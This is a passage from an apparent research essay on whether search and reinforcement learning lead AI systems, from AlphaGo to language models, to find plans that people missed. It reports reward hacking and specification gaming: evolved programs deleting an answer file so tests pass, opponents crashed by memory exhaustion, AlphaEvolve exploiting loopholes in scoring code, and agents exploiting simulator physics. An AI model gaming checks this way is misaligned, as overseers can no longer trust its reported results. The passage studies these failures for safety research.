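$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of move $a$ in position $s$ so far, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. $P(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy network gives the move. $N(s)$ counts the simulations that have passed through the position, $N(s,a)$ counts those that tried this move, and $c$ is a constant, which DeepMind set to 5. The second term favours moves to which the policy network gives a high probability, but it shrinks as the search tries them. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program scores it with the value network and a quick playout to the end of the game, then updates the averages. After the search, it plays the move it has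 tried most often.

Silver and colleagues removed parts of the program to measure what each contributed. On their rating scale, a player rated 230 points above an opponent should win about 79% of games.

| Version, with 5 seconds per move | Rating |
| --- | --- |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |
| Search guided by a much simpler policy | 2,077 |
| Full program | 2,890 |

Good habits and search were each worth many hundreds of points.

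### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. Google, which owns AlphaGo's developer, DeepMind, put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. In a comment published by Google Arts & Culture, Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten earlier, said that the move went against all conventional teaching.

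The formula shows how a program that starts from human habits can end up playing such a move. Suppose the policy network gives the obvious move a probability of one half, the obvious move's average result is 0.1, and an untried move counts as 0. This example leaves out all the other moves.

| Probability of the unusual move | Simulations before the search first tries it |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | About 70 |
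| 1 in 10,000 | About 50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 400 million |

If the unusual move then turns out to be worth 0.3, nearly every later simulation goes to it. A move given a probability of 1 in 10,000 overtakes the obvious one after about 100,000 simulations in total, and the program plays it. These numbers only illustrate the rule, because a later version of AlphaGo played Lee and its search compared many moves at once.

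Chris Maddison, who worked on AlphaGo, gave the same explanation in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. He said human-like preferences guide the search at first, but AlphaGo "can overwhelm that bias" when it finds moves with better results. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017) infers from the published design that the value network must have rated the move very highly and could only have learned to do so from games the program played against itself. It adds that the search might never have tried the move.

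Two games later, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had also given a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, and he went on to win. Maddison said the move surprised the program and that people generally saw it as the turning point. If a habit delays a program's search for good moves of its own, it can also leave the program unprepared when its opponent plays one.

Turner's view that habits shape which plans an agent considers fits this program well, although here the habits only delayed an unusual plan, and enough simulations made up for the delay.

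### Learning without human games

AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version, started from random moves and learned only by playing itself. It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that people use, then increasingly played some variants that people hadn't known. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on games that strong players had played online. That network predicted professionals' moves better but lost to the self-taught one. AlphaZero soon applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi.

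Both programs train the policy on the results of their searches, so a move that once took 50,000 simulations to find can become the policy's top-ranked move, and the next search starts from the updated policy. Repeated training thus avoids the cap that limits best-of-n sampling.

If Turner's account is right, a program that starts from human examples should find fewer new strategies, and the comparison supports that. But human examples also helped the original AlphaGo, which searched better with the policy that imitated people than with a stronger policy from self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

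### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A program can also beat people just by calculating more accurately. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looks for ideas that can be extracted from AlphaZero and taught, to test whether it had learned something about chess that people didn't know.

Researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines of play its search preferred from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if another program could learn it from examples and if AlphaZero's games captured it better than human games did. They then turned each remaining pattern into a set of chess puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the answer.

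Four grandmasters solved some puzzles without help. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

This is 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 52 after. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that same square. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade players normally avoid. The sacrifice works because the pawn move weakened Black's king, and without that weakness White would lose. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing it.

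Schut and colleagues think people learn early which ideas belong in which positions, while AlphaZero combines them more freely. The study had only four players, no comparison group that practised in another way, and puzzles that varied in difficulty. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, and some grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but then chose another.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used a Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. After Go programs surpassed human players, professionals made better decisions. They also played previously unseen moves more often, and those new moves became better.

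The study can't separate moves that players copied from ideas they developed themselves, and the program that judged the moves may favor the same moves as the programs that players trained with. Still, professionals had studied Go intensively for decades without finding many of these improvements. Because the objective was complete, people could simply adopt the new strategies, as supporters of richer models would expect.

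### Strong play without search

Some chess programs play very well without looking ahead. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 270 million parameters on 10 million games. The network estimates the value of each legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people.

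However, the network learned those values from Stockfish, a chess program that had searched the positions in advance. So a network can learn much of what a search finds and apply it to new positions. An agent that is prevented from searching while it works may therefore still use strategies that only search would have found.

### Superhuman programs that lose to bad play

The rules of Go are exact, but a program's estimate of who is winning is a learned approximation. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked that estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by training an adversary against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The adversary's search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

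The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it didn't play Go well. Its main trick is to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group while surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the trick and beat top programs without a computer's help.

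Much more search made KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still won most games when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three defences, including repeated training against new adversaries. The defences stopped some known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring.

So an exact model of each step doesn't guarantee accurate long-range judgement. KataGo can simulate any move perfectly and still misjudge a position because it can't follow every continuation to the end. The adversary is another case of search finding a strategy people had missed. It needed detailed knowledge of one particular opponent, the kind that let Arbital's imaginary chess player pick moves likely to fool a rival.

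### Surfing on boxes

The new strategies in Go were welcome because they won games within the rules. In simulated worlds with looser rules, researchers got results they hadn't wanted or hadn't thought possible.

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes, ramps and walls. Seekers scored when any of them could see a hider, and hiders scored otherwise. Agents got no reward for using objects, and they didn't plan with a world model. Training reinforced whatever had worked over hundreds of millions of games, so the search happened through training.

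After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to block doorways with boxes and build shelters. The seekers then learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away beforehand. The seekers next discovered a strategy after the researchers had expected no more. They could climb onto a box, hold on to it and move it across the floor while standing on top, to reach the shelter and look over its wall. This "box surfing" was possible because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders eventually learned to lock every box before the seekers could move.

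In other runs, hiders used a flaw in the simulated physics to push ramps out of the play area. Before the researchers penalized leaving the area, some agents learned to take a box and run away forever.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected similar stories from dozens of researchers in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In digital evolution, a program makes random changes to a population of designs and keeps those that score best:

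- Researchers who rewarded simulated creatures for moving fast got tall creatures that simply fell over.
- A program that was supposed to repair faulty code deleted the file containing the correct answers. The test then compared an empty output with a missing file and reported a perfect score.
- In a game of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board, one program made moves extremely far away. Its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent the board, crashed and forfeited.

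The designers had left open a way to score highly, and random variation with selection found it without any of these programs understanding that it was cheating. The stories are a collection of memorable cases, so they can't show how often such searches go wrong.

### Real features and faulty copies

Whether box surfing is a mistake depends on where the designers want to use the result. In a computer game, it is a real feature of the environment, and seekers that use it win. If engineers wanted to transfer the behaviour to robots, the plan would fail, because a real robot can't drag along the box it is standing on. The simulator would then be a world model with faulty physics. The controller that Ha and Schmidhuber trained to play Doom had this problem, because its tricks worked in the learned copy of the game but not in the game itself.

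In another case from the collection, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an electronic circuit that would produce a regular oscillating signal, testing every candidate on real hardware rather than in a simulator. One successful design turned out to be a radio that picked up oscillations from nearby computers and relayed them as its output.

Improving the model would have opposite effects in these two cases. Correcting the simulator's physics would remove box surfing from the candidate plans. If Bird and Layzell had used a simulator that modeled only the circuit, adding radio waves to it would have made the radio available.

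### Mathematics with an automatic checker

Recent systems search areas much less confined than a board game, but a computer can still check each result. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to propose changes to a piece of code, runs each version, scores it automatically and builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needs. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time.

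The mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues later tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) that it sometimes exploited loopholes in the scoring code. For instance, if the code checked a condition only at selected points, a proposed solution could pass the check but violate the condition between those points.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) designed a test with far fewer loopholes. Bloom, who runs a website about the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, chose 68 open conjectures he considered especially difficult and interesting. A language model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof.

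The checker runs separately from the model's workspace and tests every submission from scratch. It rejects proofs that redefine a term, assume the result as an axiom or prove a statement that only resembles the original. Even in pure mathematics, where "correct" has an exact meaning, the designers had to block ways of scoring without solving the problem.

Epoch AI, a research organization, gave five language models one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a budget of $300. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 and the others solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved 5, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

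One of the five was a problem that Erdős posed at 18 and called perhaps his first serious one. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection adds up to a different total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in a set of $n$ such numbers, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be as small a fraction of $2^n$ as one likes if the set is large enough. It succeeded in two of four attempts.

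More search found more, as supporters of limits would predict, but the gains were uneven. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, and a first look suggests it used three different arguments. Epoch AI made 172 attempts at 56 of the unsolved problems, and none succeeded. Some attempts may have failed because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. Epoch mentions an 18-page proof that needed 1.2 million lines.

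Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. It is less clear how new the ideas are. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that the solution to a famous problem may be a small change to a known method that everyone had overlooked, and that experts need time to distinguish such a change from a new idea. For a planner, an overlooked combination of familiar steps still counts as a plan that people had missed.

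### How much carries over to the world

Because the rules of Go are exact, AlphaGo can simulate an odd move thousands of times and get the correct next position each time. The parcel robot has to rely on a learned model, since it can't set off the fire alarm 50,000 times to see how the building responds. The model's errors build up over long plans, so some of the plans the robot finds would fail on the first real attempt. A search of the same size should therefore find fewer unexpected strategies that work in a building than on a board.

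Competition also makes it useful for game programs to keep searching, because a Go opponent may exploit any move short of the best. A delivery planner can stop at the first acceptable route, unless engineers reward it for every second saved.

The boundaries of the model matter even more. AlphaGo's moves couldn't hurt anyone, however strange they were, because its world model covered only the board. Its search was very thorough and still harmless, which gives some support to people who would restrict an agent's knowledge to one field. But the noughts-and-crosses program shows how easily such a restriction can fail. Its designers thought of the game as marks on a grid, but the environment that scored the program also included the opponents' memory.

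The games also don't show how often a new plan would be harmful. In chess and Go the objective was complete, so people welcomed nearly every surprise. Most of the unwelcome surprises came from objectives or simulators with gaps. The same kind of search produced both kinds of surprise, which supports the claim that an optimizer will use whatever raises its score. But it doesn't show what share of the extra plans in a real workplace would be like box surfing rather than AlphaZero's bishop move.

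Writing software is more like these games than making deliveries is. An agent that writes code can run it, see at once whether it passes the tests, restore the earlier version and try again many times. But passing the tests is usually much further from what the user wants than winning is from what a Go player wants.

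## Do language models search for plans or repeat human ones?

AlphaGo's code has an identifiable part that searches, but a language model has no such part. The model is a network that gives a probability to every possible next token, and it writes a plan by drawing one token after another. If it writes a good plan for delivering parcels, the text alone doesn't show whether it compared several plans or produced the kind of plan people usually write.

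On the imitation hypothesis, a model has learned which steps people tend to take in which situations and strings them together. On the search hypothesis, it predicts where different steps would lead and chooses among them, either inside the network or in the text it writes before it answers. The hypotheses predict different results:

| Test | If the model imitates | If the model searches |
| --- | --- | --- |
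| Rename everything in a problem but keep its rules | It does much worse | It does about as well |
| Keep the rules but start from a strange situation | It breaks the rules more often | It keeps to the rules |
| Look inside the network | Later steps leave no trace | Later steps affect earlier ones |
| Allow more thinking on an unfamiliar problem | It gains little | It gains a lot |

A model can also imitate the way people search, by writing out one route, identifying a problem and trying another, so most evidence suggests that models partly search for plans and partly repeat human ones. The balance affects how likely a model is to propose plans like the parcel robot's alarm route. A model that only repeats human plans is unlikely to propose that route, even if it has learned the contents of the fire-safety manual.

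### Predicting text and playing characters

The best-known account of language models as imitators is *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus about models trained only to predict text, such as GPT-3. Janus compares such a model to the laws of physics, which determine what a person will do next but have no goals of their own. The same model writes a burglar's plans when it continues a story about a burglar and a detective's plans when it continues a police report. Janus calls the model a simulator and the characters simulacra.

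On this account, a language model uses its knowledge of fire alarms in a plan only if the text so far describes a character who would think of using one. This resembles Turner's view that an agent's habits shape the plans it proposes, except that the habits belong to the character.

Janus's argument allows for predictors that search. A model may have to analyse a chess position to predict the next line of a grandmaster's analysis, and Janus argues that a predictor can simulate agents with any goal, as far as its abilities allow. The comparison with physics fits current models less well, because developers now train them further with reinforcement learning to complete tasks.

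### Blocks with strange names

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University used Blocksworld, a classic puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, to test whether language models imitate human plans. The player can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. In a version called Mystery Blocksworld, the researchers kept the rules but changed the words. Picking up a block became "attack", and a block that sat on another block "craved" it. The change doesn't affect an ordinary planning program, which uses only the rules.

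In 2023 GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and less than 5% of the disguised ones, which is roughly what the imitation hypothesis predicts. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) found that other ordinary language models did just as badly on the disguised version. In the same paper, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 37% of the problems with random names and took nearly two minutes on each. A classical planning program solved all of them in about a quarter of a second each.

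The group's follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), reports that o1-preview solved 97.8% of ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. On a set of delivery problems, disguising the names lowered its score from 94% to 52%.

Those scores are now out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks in eight domains for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, some far harder than the earlier tests. One Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, while the usual test has at most five. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. A disguised version of the tasks replaced all the names with random strings.

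| Planner | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a prize-winning planning program | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Language models used to score much lower on planning puzzles when the terms were renamed, which was the best evidence that they were imitating human plans. That drop has nearly disappeared in the strongest models, and the older, easier tests no longer separate good models from each other. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Google's small Gemini 3 Flash solves about 97% of a problem set that includes Mystery Blocksworld, a renamed version of the Blocksworld puzzle.

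Memory doesn't seem to explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on the disguised puzzles. Corrêa and colleagues read its reasoning and found that it often recognized a puzzle from its structure in four of the eight domains, but never in the other four. If memory explained the results, the disguise should have hurt performance much more in the domains where the model never recognized the puzzle. But it lost 7 of 141 tasks in those domains and 7 of 104 in the others.

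A valid plan for a new problem also doesn't prove that the planner searched. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks. This well-known method always works and doesn't require comparing plans. The models did especially well in domains where the same few actions repeat. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a warehouse, a careless push can make the goal impossible. Gemini solved 15 of 45 Sokoban tasks, compared with 22 for the planning program. But Gemini beat the planning program 25 to 21 in a floor-painting domain, where careless moves can also make the goal impossible.

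### A rhyme chosen before the line

Researchers can test for planning more directly by changing a network's internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". It could have written most of that line without a plan and looked for a rhyme at the last word.

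The researchers used a second network to break the model's activity into features, each of which tends to become active for a recognizable idea. At the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led naturally to "green", although "green" doesn't rhyme with the first line. In a sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the word whose feature they had added about 70% of the time.

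The intervention changed words in the middle of the line as well as the last word, so the model must have used the planned ending to choose the words before it. Two possible endings were active at once, which looks like a very short list of candidate plans. But a line of verse is only a few words long, and the researchers said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

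### Two moves ahead without a search program

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for a longer plan in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They ran the network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, without its search. They chose puzzles in which the player makes a move, the opponent replies and the player moves again.

For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly different board on which the right first move was no longer right. They ran the network on both boards, then ran it on the original again with its internal activity for one square replaced by its activity for the same square on the altered board. If the network then gave the right move a lower probability, it must have been using what it had stored about that square.

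The square where the player's second move would end was unusually important to the network's choice of first move. Some parts of the network carried information from that square back to the square of the first move, and blocking them hurt the network's choices much more than blocking similar parts. A simple program trained to read the network's activity could predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

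Leela shows that a network can learn to look ahead without anyone programming it to. Its training encouraged this unusually strongly, since it rewarded the network for matching the results of long searches. Language models train on few texts that record such results. The experiment also showed Leela looking only two moves ahead along a single line of play, which is much less than comparing many lines.

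### What a capable agent has to know

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that if an agent can reach a wide enough variety of goals, anyone who watches its choices can work out a model of its environment.

The proof works by offering the agent a choice of goals. Suppose that the lift in the parcel robot's building comes promptly on 70% of calls. An experimenter gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways: the lift comes promptly on at most 10 of the next 50 calls, or it comes promptly on more than 10. The robot's first action has to show which one it is pursuing. A capable robot picks "more than 10". The experimenter then raises the threshold until the robot switches to "at most", which happens at about 35, or 70% of 50. The same method works for any action and result.

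If $P$ is the true probability and $\hat P$ the experimenter's estimate, the error is at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and $\delta$ measures how far its success rate can fall below that of the best possible agent. With $\delta = 0.1$, it succeeds at least 90% as often. For the lift and a perfect agent, the error is at most 6.5 percentage points if the goals have up to 101 steps, and at most 0.65 points if they have up to 10,001.

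The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of situations, all fully visible to the agent, and rules that never change. The agent must also be able to get from any situation to any other and do well on every goal of the relevant kind. A language model on a real computer sees only part of its surroundings, can permanently delete files and fails at many goals, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. The researchers also proved that an agent pursuing only immediate goals doesn't need a world model.

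The result supports the view that competence and knowledge come together. If it carries over to real agents even roughly, developers can't keep an agent ignorant of how its surroundings work and also expect it to achieve long and varied goals there. The result doesn't show whether the agent searches, because an enormous table listing the right action for every situation and goal would pass the experimenter's test without comparing any options.

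### What pass@k measures

If a model is mostly an imitator, reinforcement learning might turn it into something else, because it rewards whatever works. Researchers disagree about whether this training creates new solutions or makes existing ones more common. Much of the dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is right. If each answer is right with probability $p$, then

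$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A plan with a probability of 0.0001 per draw almost never appears in ten draws, but it has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000. Pass@k with a large k therefore shows which solutions a model can produce at all, while pass@1 shows which ones it usually produces.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as the number of tries grew. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 tries.

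Suppose a test contains equal numbers of easy and hard problems. The original model solves an easy problem on 20% of tries and a hard one on 1%. Training raises the success rate on easy problems to 90% but lowers it to zero on hard ones.

| Tries per problem | Original model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.5% | 45% |
| 10 | 49% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve. But they found that training a model on a stronger model's answers could give it new ways of reasoning.

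With a large k, a model can also succeed by luck. The answers in one popular mathematics contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the hardest problems by hand and found that most of the original models' successes included at least one valid line of reasoning, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole result.

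### When longer training finds more

*ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, reached a different conclusion after training a small model for much longer, on about 136,000 problems of many kinds. In one planning puzzle, where robot arms pass boxes across a grid, the original model failed no matter how many tries it had, while the trained model usually succeeded. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. On some mathematics problems where it was already good, training narrowed the range of what it could solve, as Yue and colleagues had found.

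Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented functions that rearrange strings of letters, gave them meaningless names and taught a model each one. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions. Afterwards the model could solve some problems that combined three or more, which it had never practised. Reinforcement learning on single functions didn't have this effect, and neither did showing the model worked examples of the combinations. Another late-2025 study by Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggests why results differ. In experiments with artificial problems, reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve in 128 tries only if the training problems were slightly too hard for it but not out of reach.

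The distinction between finding new plans and making existing ones more likely is less clear than it seems in this dispute. If a model has a 0.4% chance of solving a problem on each try, it will still fail 256 times in a row about 36% of the time, so a run of failures doesn't show that the model couldn't find a solution. Suppose a plan has 200 steps and an untrained model gets each one right 90% of the time. It produces the whole plan only about once in 1.4 billion tries, so in practice nobody would see the plan, even though each step is common. If training raises the figure for each step to 99.5%, the plan appears in 37% of tries.

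Unlike best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning can make a plan common even if no practical number of samples would have found it. For safety, this matters more than whether we call the process search or repetition. Researchers disagree about how rare a plan can be before training fails to find it.

### Chess against an opponent who plays at random

Chess is another way to compare imitation with search, because a game can go from a familiar position to an unfamiliar one within a few moves. In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had language models play whole games, first against an opponent that moved at random. At each turn, a model could request the board, request a list of legal moves, or make a move. It had no record of earlier moves.

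Models trained to reason won 45% of their games on average, while other models won 0.7%. Most of the second group's games ended because the model repeatedly gave invalid instructions, and nearly all the rest were draws. Someone who has only memorized common games might not know how to respond to nonsensical moves, so the second group's results are roughly what the imitation hypothesis predicts.

The researchers then matched the best models against a chess engine of adjustable strength. OpenAI's o3, at its low reasoning setting, earned a rating of about 758. The average on chess.com was 611, and the world champion's rating was 2,839. More reasoning improved results against the random player by up to 20 percentage points. Asking three or five copies of a model for suggestions and having another copy combine them made little difference. That would make sense if more reasoning helped by letting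 a model look further ahead, which extra suggestions don't do. Most of these results rest on about 30 games.

Newer models are much stronger. By April 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 1,511 on the project's public list, 425 points above GPT-5, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko. An anonymous website, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, uses a different scale on which random play scores 400. In November 2026 it gave GPT-6 Astra 1,996 points and Gemini 4 Carbon 2,243, the latter from only 13 games. The site is most useful for comparing the same model with and without reasoning. GPT-5.1 scores 487 if it answers at once, barely better than random play, and 1,430 if it reasons first.

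One exception on the same list is GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model that scores 1,643 without reasoning, higher than GPT-5.1 scores with it. It was probably good at continuing the many recorded games in its training text. So imitation and reasoning can both lead to decent chess, and a rating earned from the normal starting position doesn't show which one a model relied on.

### Positions nobody would reach

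In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tried to separate the two by varying how familiar a position was. They used positions that had appeared in at least 1,000 games by strong players, positions reached by ten random moves from each side, and positions with pieces placed on random squares. The rules are the same in all three groups, so a model that has learned them should follow them equally well in each.

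| Kind of position | Illegal moves, Gemini 3 Flash | Illegal moves, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common in strong players' games | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| After random moves | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Pieces on random squares | 51.6% | 72.0% |

Among results from fairly recent models, these support the imitation hypothesis most strongly, but they come from the lowest reasoning settings. Claude also gave unreadable answers in 14% of all cases, and the researchers counted these as illegal. Even if all of them were in the last group, about 29% of Claude's answers in that group would still have been readable but illegal moves.

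Reasoning greatly improved GPT-5's moves. Pleiss and colleagues measured how much each move worsened a position, in hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as 1,000. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's average loss fell from roughly 850 to 299 on the random boards and from about 51 to 12 on the familiar ones. The researchers point out that the percentage improvement was smaller on the random boards, although the model wrote about five times as much there, and suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve what it knows. I find this reading too strong, because the absolute gain was far larger on the random boards and some of those boards may be harder. Leela, which made no illegal moves, also lost more on the random boards, 54 compared with 4 on the familiar ones.

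A network trained only on chess follows the rules more reliably. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) removed certain positions from the training data, such as those in which one side has three queens. The network still made legal moves in about 97% of such positions. Its ability to find good moves carried over much less well. On boards with up to 15 white knights, 90% of its moves were legal, but it found the best move only 2% of the time, compared with 56% in ordinary positions.

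### Thirty games with the same cards

A player planning in an unfamiliar game also has to try different approaches. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models played an obscure card-based game, Earthborne Rangers, up to 30 times in a row. They had the rules and could take notes. Only the last fifth of the games counted, so the models were free to experiment in the rest.

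Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve, and they stayed far below an experienced player, who reached 20 of 21 objectives. Players build a deck of cards before each game, and the best decks can score about twice as much as the worst. There are 32 broad types of deck, but each model used one type in at least half of its practice games, and in some cases in all of them. Newer models, if anything, tried fewer types than older ones.

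This fits the idea that habits limit which plans an agent proposes. The models knew about the other cards and had good reason to try them, but rarely did. A written strategy guide raised their scores by 2 to 3.5 objectives, and a later, more detailed guide helped more, so part of the problem was coming up with good plans rather than carrying them out. Epoch AI warns that better tools or instructions might reveal more ability, though a few informal attempts did not.

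### Thinking time, training and outside planners

Whether a language model searches for plans or repeats human ones depends heavily on how long it thinks. Most models behave much like imitators in sufficiently strange situations when they answer without written reasoning, but reasoning often lets them work out consequences they couldn't predict at once. They need to reason for longer when memory doesn't help. Gemini 3.1 Pro used far more tokens on the disguised planning tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model, typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a Mystery Blocksworld problem, many more than for the ordinary version.

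Training also affects whether a model searches or repeats human plans. GPT-4.1 solved none of the disguised tasks and GPT-5 solved 152, which Corrêa and colleagues attribute mainly to training for problems that need reasoning. But skill in one field doesn't carry over to every other, as the card game shows. A model may search well in software and mathematics, where developers have trained it most, and rely on learned patterns elsewhere.

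The question can disappear when an outside tool does the search. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, language models translate a problem into a standard planning format and pass it to a classical planner. This raised GPT-5 mini's average score from about 77% to 92%. The planner doesn't favor familiar plans, so the model's habits matter only through what it includes in the translation. If a model described the parcel robot's building and included the fire alarm's effect on the doors, the planner would treat the alarm route like any other. AlphaEvolve similarly uses a separate program to select which of a model's suggestions to build on.

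### A game with invented rules

Lunt argues in *Shallow vs. Deep Thinking* that language models only reuse insights that people found by searching, and that finding new ones takes as much computing as AlphaGo Zero needed to learn Go. He proposes a test that would rule out borrowed insights. A computer generates the rules of a new game at random, with two choices at each turn, and the model has to work out whether the first player can force a win within a certain number of moves. Lunt saw no point in running the test because he thought language models would obviously fail. Since then, GPT-6 Astra has disproved a conjecture that Erdős made as a teenager. This is hard to reconcile with the strictest version of Lunt's view, even if the proof combines known methods.

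A version of Lunt's test could distinguish the hypotheses if it varied the length of the game and didn't let the model run code. A game of 10 moves has 1,024 possible sequences, and one of 20 moves has about a million. An imitator should do no better than chance at either length. A model that checks every sequence in writing should succeed at the short game but run out of tokens at the long one. A model that discovers a useful pattern in the rules should succeed at both.

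To test the claim about added knowledge, researchers could give a model invented rules for a delivery task and ask for thousands of plans. They would then add one rule that serves a harmless purpose but also opens a faster route that does some damage, and ask again. A model that imitates should rarely use the new route, because nobody has written about it, whereas a model that searches should start using it soon after the rule is added, and more often when it reasons for longer. Researchers could repeat the test after reinforcement learning that rewards only speed, to see whether a route that was rare or absent becomes common. With access to the model's internal activity, they could also suppress the features that represent the end of the route, as Anthropic's researchers did with "rabbit", and check whether the route's first step changes.

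## Do language-model agents reach goals by unintended technical routes?

A language-model agent runs a command or calls a program, reads the result, and decides what to do next. Unlike a model that only writes out a plan for stacking blocks, it can edit files and look things up, so an unintended plan can have real effects.

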